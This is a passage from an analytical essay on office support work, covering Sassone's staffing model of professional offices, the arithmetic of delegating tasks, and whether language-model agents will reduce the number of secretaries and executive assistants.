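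A recent dispute in Britain concerns the costs that Sassone tried to measure. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton cut between 40 and 100 personal assistant and support jobs and moved work to a sister company in India, according to HRreview's *The end of the office secretary as roles face outsourcing and AI*. Lucy Brazier, who founded a magazine for executive assistants, objected that assistants had been saving partners around a quarter of their time. She suggested valuing that time at 25 percent of the partners' combined pay.

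The firm had about 250 partners, who had just received an average of £682,000 each. A quarter of that, using Brazier's figure, is nearly £43 million a year. If the firm cut 100 jobs that cost £50,000 each (a guess, and probably a generous one), it saved £5 million. The comparison is not really fair, because the Indian company took over the work and many partners may have lost no help. A partner's share of the profits is also a poor measure of what an extra hour of his time would earn. But on these figures the firm would lose money if partners spent even 3 percent of their time, a little over an hour a week, on tasks that assistants used to do. Brazier gave no evidence for her figure. The firm did not say how many hours it expected partners to lose, and may well not have counted them, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

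### Back offices and professional offices

Companies had good reason to think computers could replace clerks, because they had seen it happen. Sassone regards the automation of payroll, billing, order entry and claims processing in the 1960s and 1970s as largely successful. These are back-office functions, in which the clerical work arrives from outside. In what Sassone calls a professional office, managers and professionals produce things such as designs, loans or advice, and they generate the support work themselves.

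A company can trust its payroll as a measure of success only if other staff haven't taken over the work of the people it cut. A claims office that handles 1,000 claims a week with fifty clerks, and later handles the same 1,000 with thirty, has become more productive, because no one else is doing the other twenty clerks' work. But if an engineering department cuts its secretaries from ten to six, the engineers still need letters typed, trips booked and drawings filed. The payroll falls in both offices, although in the second the work may only have moved to the engineers.

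Rittenhouse describes how Citibank reorganised the department that handled letters of credit, which are a bank's promises to pay a seller once the right documents arrive. The bank measured a 40 percent improvement, based on the reduction in staff, a reasonable measure for this kind of office. The improvement came from simpler procedures, before any automation, so some of the success that companies credited to computers in the back office may have come from simplifying the work first.

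Salesmen for office technology used back-office successes to sell equipment to professional offices. A Government of Canada publication (1981) warned that much "office automation" was really another way of automating clerical processes, when the aim should be to make managers and professionals more productive. Many companies would have done well to follow that advice for the rest of the decade. A new engineering workstation might let an engineer finish more designs, but each design needs documents, copies and meetings, so the engineers may need more support staff. Sassone built a small supply-and-demand model of an office to work out when this happens.

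The distinction is imperfect because many departments do both kinds of work. Sassone lists accounting among the typical back-office functions, yet one of his twenty departments was an accounting department with 119 people, which presumably included both clerks who processed invoices and professionals who analysed the results. A company can also shift back-office work to its customers, as banks did with cheque deposits, and then the fall in payroll again overstates how much work has gone.

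Business writers often use "back office" more loosely, for finance, human resources, computing and other departments that serve the rest of a company. McKinsey Quarterly's *Why don't back-office efficiency drives stick?*, which uses the term this way, reports that after a year of cost-cutting only about 40 percent of companies have achieved the savings they planned, and that by the fourth year 90 percent of the costs have come back. McKinsey advises companies on cutting costs, so it benefits from the idea that they do it badly on their own. But Sassone's account would also predict one of its explanations, that sweeping cuts make these departments less effective and so provoke resistance. A personnel department largely does work for managers elsewhere in the firm. If it shrinks, those managers have to do some of that work themselves, and after a few years they may have enough influence to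 get the staff back.

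## When handing work to someone else pays

A manager who hands a task to an assistant has to explain what he wants and look over the result, and for a small task that can take longer than doing it himself. Sassone's staffing calculation left out this time.

Handing over a task pays when:

briefing and checking time + (helper's time × relative wage) < principal's own time

The relative wage is the helper's pay divided by the principal's. In Sassone's example below, a support worker earns $30,000 and a professional earns $75,000, so the relative wage is 0.4. An hour of the support worker's time therefore costs the company as much as 24 minutes of the professional's.

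### A letter and a short e-mail

Suppose a manager needs 30 minutes to write and type a letter himself. If he dictates it and checks it afterwards, he spends 8 minutes and his secretary spends 15. Counting each of the secretary's minutes as 0.4 of his, the letter takes the equivalent of 8 + 0.4 × 15 = 14 minutes of his time, less than half as much, so he should hand it over. These times are illustrative but close to figures from the period. The Toronto paper company's 7.5 minutes of dictation and 17.5 of typing are equivalent to 14.5 minutes. If the secretary needs 20 minutes, as The Christian Science Monitor estimated for the 1960s, the total is 16 minutes.

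Now suppose the manager can answer a short e-mail in 2 minutes. Telling the secretary what to say and glancing at her reply takes him 1.5 minutes, and she needs 2 minutes to write it. Handing it over takes the equivalent of 1.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.3 minutes of his time, so he should answer it himself.

The e-mail isn't worth handing over because explaining the reply takes nearly as long as writing it. It would be worth handing over if explaining were quicker. Ann, the research manager who marked each of her messages with one of five flags, may have needed only 15 seconds per message. At that speed, a delegated reply takes about one minute instead of two.

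The executive's pay matters too. If his assistant earns a quarter as much as he does, the short e-mail costs 2 minutes of his pay whether he writes it himself or hands it over. An executive who earns more than four times as much as his assistant therefore saves money by handing it over. This is a better reason than status for some executives to have kept dictating their e-mails, though it probably doesn't apply to the young head of a charity whom Feldman met.

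Wages are only a rough guide to what people's time is worth. If the secretary is waiting for something to do, her two minutes cost the company nothing extra, and even the short e-mail is worth handing over. If the manager has nothing useful to do with the time he would save, he might as well type the letter himself.

A tool that speeds up the work makes delegation less attractive, even if it helps the secretary just as much as the manager. Suppose that it speeds up everything except the 8 minutes of briefing and checking:

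| Speed of the work | Cost if the manager does the letter | Cost if he hands it over |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Twice as fast | 15 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Three times as fast | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Four times as fast | 7.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |

The tool shortens the typing but not the time the manager and secretary spend discussing it. Once the work is three times as fast, the manager gains nothing by delegating it, even though the secretary still costs less and types just as well. The table exaggerates the effect, because no typing tool speeds up the part of the 30 minutes that the manager spends deciding what to say. On the other hand, a manager who was learning to type probably gained more from a word processor than a secretary who already typed well.

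Managers don't usually work out whether handing over a task saves the company money, and they have little reason to. Attewell's *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox*, a review of why heavy spending on computers seemed to have done so little for productivity, points out that people in an office notice effort much more than cost. A manager with a secretary hands over a short e-mail because explaining it takes him a minute and a half and typing it would take two minutes. He leaves out the secretary's time, which the company pays for.

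Attewell says that an executive may take less time to write a memo on a computer than to assign it to a secretary, but that writing it may still be less efficient, given their salaries. This is right if he counts the secretary's time as well as the executive's. Suppose a memo takes the executive 20 minutes alone, or 8 minutes of the executive's time and 15 of the secretary's. Writing it alone takes less total time, but if the secretary earns 40% of the executive's wage, delegating it costs less. If Attewell means only the executive's time, the claim can't be right, because a task that takes longer to explain than to do isn't worth delegating even to someone who works for nothing.

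### An office with 36 people

A company has to employ a set number of support workers because it can't choose a new number for each task, and people then divide the work as best they can. Sassone built a small model to show how an office's output changes with that number.

His example office has four managers, twenty professionals and twelve support workers, who each work 40 hours a week, or 1,440 hours in total. Managers spend 30 percent of their time, or 48 hours, on management. Managers and professionals lose 15 percent of their time to non-productive activities and support workers lose 10 percent, which takes another 192 hours. That leaves 1,200 hours for professional and support work combined.

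The other assumption is the support ratio, the hours of support work that each hour of managerial or professional work calls for. Sassone sets it at 2. An hour of engineering, say, creates two hours of typing, filing, copying and arranging. If P is the weekly hours of professional work, then:

- the hours left for support work are 1,200 − P
- the hours of support work needed are 2 × (48 + P)

Someone has to do the support work, so the hours available for it, 1,200 − P, must equal the hours needed, 96 + 2P. This gives P = 368. The office does 368 hours of professional work a week and 832 hours of support work. The twelve support workers can do only 432 of those 832 hours, so managers and professionals do the other 400. The average professional spends 44 percent of the week on support work and 41 percent on professional work.

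Suppose the company now cuts the support staff from twelve to six. The office loses 216 productive hours, leaving 984 for professional and support work. Solving 984 − P = 96 + 2P gives P = 296. Professional work falls by 72 hours, or 20 percent, while payroll falls by only 8 percent, from $2.26 million to $2.08 million.

The office loses 72 hours of professional work instead of 216, because each hour of professional work that people stop doing also removes two hours of support work. The office is still worse off. Each of the six support workers cost $30,000 a year and made room for 12 hours of professional work a week, which comes to about $74,000 a year at the office's original average cost.

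Companies usually cut support staff while buying equipment, so Sassone also looked at the two changes together. If a tool makes everyone 25 percent faster at support work, each professional hour needs only 1.6 hours of support work instead of 2. P then rises to 349, 5 percent below the original 368.

If the tool speeds up professional work instead, as an engineering workstation might, it helps much less, because a professional who gets through 25 percent more in an hour also creates 25 percent more support work. Output still falls by 14 percent if the support staff is halved, and rises by only 7 percent if all twelve support workers stay.

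The table compares these cases. Sassone's paper gives the output and payroll figures, but not the last row or the cost per unit of output (payroll divided by professional output). Both follow from his equations.

| Case | Support workers | Professional output (hours a week) | Change in output | Change in payroll | Change in cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 368 | | | |
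| Cut, no tool | 6 | 296 | −20% | −8% | +14% |
| Cut, professional work 25% faster | 6 | 317 | −14% | −8% | +7% |
| Cut, support work 25% faster | 6 | 349 | −5% | −8% | −3% |
| No cut, professional work 25% faster | 12 | 394 | +7% | 0% | −7% |
| No cut, support work 25% faster | 12 | 432 | +17% | 0% | −15% |

### Was the cut a mistake?

Sassone wrote that firms that halved their support staff after buying either kind of tool had made "squarely the wrong decisions". The figures support his view of the workstation, at least on cost. His verdict is much easier to dispute for the tool that speeds up support work. In that case, the office produces 5 percent less, but its payroll is 8 percent lower, so each hour of professional work costs about 3 percent less than before.

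Sassone says office productivity can mean either professional output per hour worked or the cost of each unit of professional output. By either definition, the office with the better support tool has become more productive. Thirty-six people used to produce 368 hours of professional work, and thirty now produce 349, so output per hour worked has risen 14 percent.

The 3 percent saving doesn't include the price of the equipment. If that comes to more than about $63,000 a year, or $2,100 for each of the thirty remaining staff, the saving disappears. A company that paid 1977 prices for its word processors might well have lost money, while one that bought cheap personal computers fifteen years later might have come out ahead.

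The best defence of Sassone is that the company could have done better with the same tool by keeping all twelve support workers, which would have raised output by 17 percent and cut the cost per unit by 15 percent. In a similar example, he adds the condition that the office must be able to use the extra professional hours profitably. An engineering department with a backlog of projects can do so, but a legal department that handles whatever disputes arise may have no use for them.

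Even if the company wants no extra output, the model favours cutting professionals over support workers. With the faster tool, the office could match its original output of 368 hours and have about 166 productive hours to spare. That would let the company cut either 4.6 support workers, saving about $139,000 a year, or 4.9 professionals, saving about $367,000. Sassone gives neither figure, but both follow from his equations. On his assumptions, halving the support staff was therefore a poor choice, though better than leaving the office as it was if the tool was cheap.

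These assumptions, however, favour support workers too much to be plausible. In the model, adding a support worker on $30,000 makes room for 12 more hours of professional work a week, while adding a professional on $75,000 provides only 11.3, because professionals lose more of their time to non-productive activities. Sassone notes that the office would gain from hiring more than the six extra support workers in one of his examples. If the equations hold, it should keep hiring until it has about 45 support workers for its 24 managers and professionals.

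No sensible manager would do that, for the reason the short e-mail illustrates. In the model, a principal can hand over every piece of support work, the helper takes as long over it as the principal would, and neither spends any time explaining it. If each hour of help instead takes half an hour of a principal's time for briefing and checking, another support worker makes room for only 6 hours of professional work a week, worth about $37,000 a year at the office's average cost. That is still more than the $30,000 salary, but not by enough to justify a staffing policy.

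### How fast the tool has to be

Sassone tested only a 25 percent speed-up, but his equations also show how much a tool must speed up work before the company can halve the support staff without ending up worse off.

To keep output at 368 hours of professional work, the smaller office must still complete the support work that originally took 832 hours. Professional work leaves 616 of its 984 productive hours for support, so support work has to become 35 percent faster (832 / 616 = 1.35).

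Keeping the cost per unit the same takes a smaller speed-up. Payroll has fallen by 8 percent, so output can fall by 8 percent too, to about 339 hours. The office then has 645 hours to do 773 hours' worth of support work, which requires a speed-up of 20 percent, not counting the cost of the tool. Sassone's 25 percent lies between the two break-even points, so in his example both output and the cost per unit fell.

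The result depends on the support ratio, and a ratio of 2 looks high. In the diaries Sassone collected, technical and administrative support work took about 1.1 hours for each hour of management and professional work. At that ratio, the break-even points rise to about 26 percent for cost and 49 percent for output. A tool that speeds up support work saves fewer hours in an office that has less of it, so a 25 percent speed-up no longer lowers the cost per unit. A company that assumed too high a ratio would overestimate the tool's benefit.

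Now suppose the ratio is 2 again and the tool doubles the speed of support work. The office with six support workers then produces 468 hours of professional work, 27 percent more than it did with twelve. On that evidence, halving the support staff looks like an easy decision.

But this assumes that each hour of professional work still needs the same amount of support work. If people ask for more drafts, more copies or better-looking charts because these have become easy to produce, the support ratio rises. At double speed, 616 hours of support work produce what used to take 1,232. That is 2.96 hours at the old pace for each of the 416 hours of management and professional work, 48 percent above the original ratio of 2. So if the support work demanded per professional hour rises by about 48 percent, the 27 percent gain disappears and the office is back at 368 hours. If it rises by about 67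 percent, the cost per unit also returns to its original level.

### How demand rose with the new machines

Attewell studied how the amount of work changed when firms in the New York area introduced computer systems for tasks such as processing invoices, entering orders or analysing loan risks. He had complete figures for 489 systems. Managers reported that output per worker rose by an average of 78 percent compared with the previous technology, but that the volume of work rose by 76 percent. Together, these averages mean the firms needed almost as many people as before.

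Employment on the task did not change in 61 percent of the cases studied, and the rest divided almost evenly between cuts and increases. On net, the new systems added jobs equal to 1.3 percent of the firms' total employment.

If support work in Sassone's office sped up by 78 percent and the support ratio rose by 76 percent, halving the support staff would reduce professional output to about 299 hours, barely more than the 296 hours the office produces with no tool.

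That comparison is probably too harsh. Attewell's figures are for the total volume of work, and some of that work must have grown because business was growing. A firm that sells more has more invoices to process, but it also has more managers and professionals, so its support ratio may not rise. Firms may also have started by computerising the tasks they expected to expand. Many of these systems did back-office work, whereas Sassone's model is about professional offices.

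In professional offices, the extra work came partly from revision. Card and colleagues, whose experiment Attewell describes, found that people who composed on a word processor made nearly five times as many changes as people who wrote by hand. Some changes corrected errors or altered margins and typefaces, but the largest difference was in refinements to the text. Independent experts judged that fewer than half of those refinements made the text easier to understand, and the finished documents were no better overall.

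Experiments of this kind don't show what people do when a deadline is close, but there is also evidence from a real workplace. Pentland studied more than a thousand auditors at the US Internal Revenue Service who had been given laptops and so did much of their own document work. They used word processing most in large or contested cases, because they believed that a professional-looking report made taxpayers more likely to accept a bad result. Using it made no difference to the outcome. The auditors thought that the computers improved the quality of their work, but no software feature was associated with faster work, and several were associated with slower work. The slower work may be because they used the software more on difficult cases, which would have taken longer anyway.

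Other people's expectations rose as well. A 1986 Washington Post article, quoted by Manthorpe, reported that managers gave office workers extra assignments because they thought the new machines could handle the load. In Britain, La Valle, Giles and Perryman drew on information from twenty large organisations for *A New Deal for Secretaries?* (1996). They reported, in a passage Manthorpe also quotes, that secretaries were typing less but that people expected considerably better and more accurate work from them.

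Steedman (1997), in *Trends in Secretarial Occupations in Selected OECD Countries, 1980-95*, found much the same in reports from eight countries. Once employers had word processors, they cared less about typing speed and more about how a document looked. In the 1950s a secretary checked the post when it arrived, twice a day. By the 1990s she was also checking e-mail, faxes and voicemail, which came in continuously, and people expected faster replies.

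Steedman's evidence also pointed to rising numbers of secretaries between 1980 and 1995, while the number of copy typists fell quickly. This would be expected if demand for support work was growing faster than machines could reduce it. However, the United States was one of the eight countries, and its combined count of secretaries, stenographers and typists had already fallen by 1994. Typists and stenographers probably account for much of that fall.

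E-mail was especially likely to create work for other people. Attewell points out that copying a message to several colleagues takes the sender almost no effort, but each of them has to read it. If a manager writes a message in 2 minutes and ten people spend half a minute each reading it, the message takes up 7 minutes of paid time, but the manager notices only the 2 minutes spent writing it.

Many of those messages are also too short to be worth delegating. Half of the assistants whom Muller and Gruen interviewed in 2005 said that their bosses received more than 100 messages a day. Answering 75 of them personally, at 2 minutes each, would take a boss 150 minutes, as long as the Toronto manager spent dictating his twenty letters in the 1950s. The Toronto manager could save time by giving his letters to a secretary, but a manager paid two and a half times as much as his secretary would be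 right to answer each of these short e-mails himself, even though this could take nearly a third of an eight-hour day.

This concern is older than office e-mail. The consultancy INPUT (1980) argued that the main expense of a document had always been handling and analysing it after it was produced. Word processors sped up production, which gave people more paper to move, read and throw away. They also made it easy to personalise letters, which needed more attention than form letters.

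Some support work did disappear. According to The Independent's *Tide of change in typing pool*, a survey of 468 organisations found that e-mail had reduced the need for secretaries to type internal messages. But 68 percent of the employers said their managers did more of their own typing than four years earlier, so some of the work had only moved to managers.

The best evidence that demand did not always cancel out the savings is Osterman's study of 40 American industries between 1972 and 1978, which Attewell also reviews. For every 10 percent increase in an industry's stock of computers, clerical employment fell by 1.8 percent after allowing for changes in output and wages. That estimate already includes the effect of any extra paperwork the industry created for each unit it produced. The data end in 1978, however, when few managers or professionals had a computer on the desk and companies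 used computers mostly for back-office work such as payroll and billing. Other people sent clerks this work, and clerks had less freedom than an engineer or an auditor to create more of it.

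## The argument from secretaries to language models, premise by premise

The usual argument from secretaries to AI has four premises:

1. A support job shrinks when a tool lets principals get its tasks done without a specialist.
2. Those tasks make up most of the job.
3. Cheaper support work does not raise demand enough to keep the specialists employed.
4. Language models are such a tool for today's support jobs.

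If all four premises are true, the number of today's support jobs will fall, but not necessarily quickly. A 40 percent fall over twenty years, as happened with secretaries, would be enough to make the conclusion true.

The second and third premises depend on each other. Suppose a tool takes over a share s of the hours in a support job, and demand for support work becomes g times what it was. Employment then becomes (1 − s) × g times its old level, so it stays the same only if g equals 1 / (1 − s).

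| Share of the job's hours that the tool takes over | Demand needed to keep every job |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times the old level |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

So the second premise is stronger than it needs to be. A tool that takes over a fifth of the hours still reduces the number of jobs unless demand rises by a quarter. The more of the job it takes over, the less likely demand is to make up for the lost hours.

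### When the tool does the task itself

Personal computers made typing easy enough for managers, who then spent their own time on much of the work their secretaries had done. An AI agent seems different because it would take work away from managers. It can draft a reply, find a free hour in the calendar and book a room, leaving the manager to brief it and check the result.

An agent's wage is close to zero, so under the rule for handing over a task, only the manager's time spent briefing and checking counts. The letter that took him 30 minutes alone, or the equivalent of 14 with a secretary, takes 8 with an agent. The short e-mail takes 1.5 minutes instead of 2, so it becomes worth handing over.

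If this holds for most small tasks, absorption could reverse. Managers could hand back the typing, filing and travel booking they took over, and people who never had a secretary would get something like one. Manthorpe describes the old secretary as an interface, the person through whom a manager used the typewriter, filing cabinet and telephone. Computers split up that role, and he thinks AI may put it back together.

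The gain on short e-mails is modest, though. A boss who answers 75 of them a day would spend about 112 minutes instead of 150, and would spend all of that time telling the software what to say and reading what it wrote. To save much more, he would need a quicker way to tell it what he wants, like Ann's five flags, or an agent that could usually guess his answer.

The calculation also assumes that the agent does the job properly. If it doesn't, and the manager has to start again himself, he has lost the briefing and checking time. Handing over then pays only if the chance of an acceptable result is greater than briefing and checking time divided by his own time. For the letter that is 8/30, or 27 percent. For the short e-mail it is 1.5/2, or 75 percent. (A bad draft that needs only a small correction is less costly than this, so the real thresholds are somewhat lower.)

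In *Management as AI superpower*, published in One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick recommends weighing the same quantities. The best measurements come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test by OpenAI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work, and other experts compared a model's result with a human's without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks in the main set, a professional took 404 minutes on average to do the work, and an expert took 109 minutes to review a model's version. The threshold is therefore 109/404, also 27 percent.

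The next table shows the average time per task if the expert asks the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task whenever the model's version is worse. The last row combines the same review time with a later result from *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment.

| Model | How often its work won | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 404 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | about 464 |
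| o4-mini | 29.1% | about 398 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | about 360 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 83%, counting ties | about 180 |

GPT-4o was below the threshold, so using it made experts slower. GPT-5.4 would more than halve their time, and stronger models have come out since. But even with a model that never failed, experts would still spend the 109 minutes on review, so checking becomes the main use of their time as the models improve.

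These tasks leave out much of what an executive secretary does, because Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication between people. They also gave complete instructions, which supply far more context than a manager does by forwarding a message with the words "deal with this". When they cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

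On the other hand, the review time is probably too high, because it comes from experts seeing each task for the first time. A manager who had read fifty of an agent's replies would get quicker. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend checking each other's work, as the manager of the 1950s did when he read every letter in the book before signing it.

It still makes little difference to the specialist whether her boss types the letter or an agent does, because he manages without her either way. The first premise therefore holds, and an agent may satisfy it more fully than a word processor did.

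It does change what a human assistant has to offer. If an agent can do the task for almost nothing, an assistant is worth paying only if she needs less explaining or checking than the agent. Suppose the agent takes 8 minutes of the manager's time, while an assistant who knows the people involved takes 3 and spends 10 minutes of her own getting the letter right with an agent's help. If she earns 0.4 of his wage, her help is equivalent to 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 minutes of his time, which is less than the 8 he would spend using the agent himself. If she needs 5 minutes of his time, the total rises to 9, and he is better off without her.

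Stephanie Martinez, assistant to Oana Manolache, the head of a webinar company, seems to pass this test. Manolache had written that she would fire anyone who didn't use AI. According to *The CEO who vowed to 'fire anyone who doesn't use AI'* (Savage, 2026), the company wanted more customer reviews on a software site, and Martinez used AI to search all its customer correspondence for likely reviewers and draft the messages to them. Apparently Manolache only had to name the goal. Martinez works from El Salvador through a staffing firm, so a company that keeps a human assistant may still move the work elsewhere.

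### Accidental managers

Manthorpe expects the time spent on briefing and checking to become the shadow work of the AI era. He writes that computers made everyone an accidental secretary and that "AI will turn everyone into an accidental manager". His example is Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Cherny no longer writes code, and he and many of his colleagues supervise agents instead. Some engineers compare this to conducting an orchestra, but Manthorpe suspects that once it is an ordinary part of the working day, it will be a chore that creates as much work as it removes.

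Mollick is much more cheerful about the same prospect. He asked a class of mostly executive MBA students, few of whom had ever programmed, to create a start-up in four days using agents. He estimates that they got about ten times as far as students used to get in a semester. He credits their management experience, since they already knew how to define a job and recognise a bad result.

The two views are compatible, because Mollick's students were doctors, managers and company leaders working on something they had chosen, unlike an employee filing expenses or a manager who can't explain what he wants. Manthorpe's mother, a secretary in the 1970s, remembers taking dictation from "someone with a total inability to string a sentence together". She could ask him what he meant or quietly fix his wording. Agents can ask questions too. One reader replied to Mollick that agents can interview the user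 to produce the brief and then do a first round of checks themselves. That would save the manager considerable time, though he would still have to answer the questions.

Another reader objected that explaining an idea often leads him to change it. If so, some of the time spent briefing is also spent thinking, as it was for the marketing staff who worked out their argument while making the charts, and we shouldn't expect any tool to remove that time.

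Manthorpe's evidence comes from programming, where, as Mollick points out, the code either works or it doesn't. There is no such test for a letter to an angry customer, so office workers may have to spend a larger share of their time checking than programmers do. Their employers probably won't record that time, just as employers didn't record the hours managers spent typing.

### How much of the job a model can take over

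The economist Brad DeLong accepts that computers completely ended some jobs, such as that of a typist at the Ford Foundation when his father worked there. She spent eight hours a day typing from dictation tapes or marked-up drafts. But in *The AI Jobs Apocalypse Is Not in the Data*, DeLong argues that very few jobs resemble hers. He says most jobs contain many different tasks and survive a new technology with those tasks rearranged.

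His point applies especially to the remaining secretaries. Earlier tools took over typing, copying and filing, and the jobs that consisted mostly of those tasks went first. DeLong (2026), in *The A.I. Disruption We’ve Been Waiting for Has Arrived*, lists vanished office work and notes that the few remaining secretaries are now "admins" who coordinate and act as gatekeepers. The average secretary today is therefore harder to replace than the average secretary of 1980, and the past rate of decline may be a poor guide to the future rate.

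In Fortune (2026), Schickling, the Vanguard economist, draws a similar lesson from bank tellers. He argues that automating one task rarely eliminates many jobs unless the occupation consists of a very narrow set of activities.

The first of two replies is that earlier tools could not do these tasks because they could not read or write. A word processor could not take minutes, sort a manager's mail by importance or compose a polite refusal. Language models can do at least some of each. Deanna Danger, an executive assistant at Vanderbilt University, told Savage that she no longer takes notes in meetings because software does it, and that work that used to take her hours now takes less than five minutes. Members of a professional association described using AI to make flyers, find restaurants for events and draft procedures. These are enthusiasts who had joined an online session to swap ideas,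 and less keen colleagues may benefit less from AI. But the tasks are ordinary, and until recently assistants did them themselves.

The other reply is that a job can become rarer even if it can't be fully automated. If a model takes over 30 percent of the work of ten assistants, seven can do what remains, provided the employer can divide it among them. Employers have done this before, when secretaries who had served one manager came to serve several.

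Employers may again be assigning more managers to each assistant. *The executive assistant role isn't dying. It's getting promoted* (Stoller, 2026) quotes Adnan Khan, who runs a staffing firm for executive assistants. He says that few of his clients are cutting these jobs, and that they want more capable assistants who can use AI to support larger teams. He means this as good news, but if each assistant supports six managers instead of four, forty managers need seven assistants instead of ten.

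DeLong's argument is therefore a good reason to think that assistants won't disappear, but a weaker one to think that their number won't fall. His other evidence is about the whole economy. In mid-2026 American employers had slightly more than one vacancy for every unemployed person, and they had added 172,000 jobs in May, which is evidence against a general collapse in employment. But a single occupation can shrink for decades without showing up in figures like these. The number of American secretaries and administrative assistants fell by about 1.4 million between 2004 and 2024, or 70,000 a year, which is less than half the number of jobs employers added in that May alone.

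Whether an employer can share out what remains of a job depends on how the tasks fit together. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. In a weak bundle, the employer can give one task to AI at little cost and leave the worker with the other. The job narrows, and employment can fall if customers don't buy much more when the price drops. In a strong bundle, splitting the tasks would cost too much, so AI helps the worker without replacing any part of the job. A summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance lists what can hold a bundle together: actions that must be synchronised, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that an employer can only measure jointly. Its example is the radiologist, who also talks to patients, advises surgeons and decides hard cases.

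Typing and the rest of a secretary's work were clearly a weak bundle, since companies moved typing to another room. Scheduling and advice look like a strong bundle, but Boeing's calendar program separated them once executives could accept a meeting with a click. A bundle protects a job only if the person who decides to split it notices what will be lost, and executives often did not.

According to *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), by the economist Joshua Gans, bundling can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job that included the automated task. In an office, the top job is usually the principal's, so the job at risk is usually the support worker's.

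Pay might show whether the remaining work is becoming more skilled, but the evidence conflicts. Stoller cites a report by the pay-data company Payscale, which found that technology companies pay newly hired executive assistants $110,000 and existing ones $87,000. Manthorpe reports that a study of job advertisements in 39 countries, by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey, points to falling pay for executive secretaries because AI takes over the more expert part of their work.

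Both could be right if companies are hiring a few very senior assistants while ordinary executive secretaries become easier to replace. The Payscale figure doesn't measure how many people companies hire, and the new recruits may be doing bigger jobs than the existing staff. Khan's optimism is also less reliable because he sells the service. His firm, Viva Talent, supplied Manolache's assistant too, so the two Fortune articles on the evolving assistant are less independent than they look. Autor and Thompson (2026) apply their work on clerks to AI in *Beyond Job Displacement*, and think it very difficult to know which occupations will thrive.

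### Will a flood of messages bring back the gatekeeper?

Offices typed far more when typing became cheaper, and people should likewise write more as writing becomes cheaper. Hollis Robbins, then dean of humanities at the University of Utah, drew an optimistic conclusion from this in *Secretary jobs in the age of AI*, a guest essay on the economics writer Noah Smith's blog. Robbins predicted that anyone in an important position would face a flood of AI-written messages, many of them wrong, and would need to hire somebody sensible to sort through them, a secretary in the original sense of someone entrusted with secrets.

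The essay appeared within about two months of ChatGPT's release, since the blog New Savanna (2023) quoted it on January 27, 2023. Robbins, who was secretary to an advertising executive at *The New Yorker* in the 1980s, wants the secretary's job to return with its old standing. She blames its decline partly on feminists who told ambitious women to avoid typing, and says that most professionals now do their own secretarial work badly.

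Robbins is probably right about the flood of messages. An agent saves time for the sender but not for the reader. A manager who gets 100 messages a day and spends half a minute on each needs 50 minutes. If easier writing triples the number of messages, he needs two and a half hours.

It is less clear that he would hire a person to deal with them. Language models that can write the messages can also read them, and software that handled two thirds of the 300 would leave him with the 100 he started with. When Robbins wrote, ChatGPT could answer questions but could not manage a mailbox unsupervised. An AI agent could now plausibly do about half of the ten duties she lists for the ideal secretary, including processing 90 percent of the boss's e-mail, filing his correspondence, rearranging his calendar and remembering birthdays. The rest are more personal, such as knowing his colleagues and family,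 acting as a sounding board and keeping secrets.

Her estimate of a secretary's value has a related problem. She calculates that an executive earning $1.5 million a year can justify paying a secretary $120,000 if the secretary saves 5 hours of a 60-hour week. The arithmetic is right, because $120,000 is 8 percent of $1.5 million and 8 percent of 60 hours is 4.8. But for a manager earning $300,000, the same secretary would have to save 24 hours a week or be shared with four other managers. The calculation should also now compare the secretary with an AI agent. If software already saves the executive three of the five hours, the secretary has to save another five to justify the salary, because the executive would save those three hours without a secretary.

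This leaves room for gatekeepers at the top of large organisations, where a missed message or an indiscretion can be very expensive, but little room for the secretaries other people used to have.

According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more general argument from demand in May 2026. He cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that making something more efficient can increase its total use, and Amdahl's law from computer science, which holds that the slowest part limits the speed of a whole system. If AI does 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent becomes the bottleneck, and people can spend all their time on it. By the table above, keeping every job would then require ten times as much demand.

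In some professions, demand may grow a good deal as prices fall. Tawil reports the view that demand for health care, education and computer code is almost limitless, but doubts that firms would litigate twice as much if legal services cost half as much. Demand for support work is even less likely to grow this way, because nobody wants it for its own sake. The amount needed depends on the number of principals and the support ratio, and a manager with ten times as many scheduled meetings would have no time to do anything else.

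Also, more demand helps the specialist only if she does the extra work, and a manager can get the extra letters from an AI agent instead. Tawil's example is a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout machines and one employee to watch them. Sales per employee go up, but customers don't buy four times as many groceries.

Higher-quality work is probably the best hope for keeping up demand for support staff. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes a "focus mechanism": when a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can give more attention to the others and do them better, which may make the worker more valuable. Danger says something like this about her meetings, where she can now take part instead of worrying about the notes. But her employer has to want her to take part. Melissa Peoples, who coaches executive assistants, told Savage that some thrive with supportive bosses while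 others hear that they are not smart enough to be in the room and should just bring the coffee. Gans suspects that clerical jobs may be lost more directly than jobs in professions that depend on judgment.

So the third premise looks sound for most support jobs, though less so for assistants to the most senior people.

### Reaching many jobs at once

Earlier office tools generally took over one task and left other clerical jobs open. When dial telephones closed off switchboard jobs to young women, for example, many became typists instead. Language models can take minutes, answer customers' questions, check invoices and draft personnel letters, so a clerk who leaves one of these jobs may find that the same software can do the next one too.

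Amodei calls this "cognitive breadth" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). In his example, entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so graduates could switch fields if a technology disrupted only one of them. If it disrupts all three, they lose their nearest alternatives. He adds that AI would also be good at many of the new jobs that normally appear after automation.

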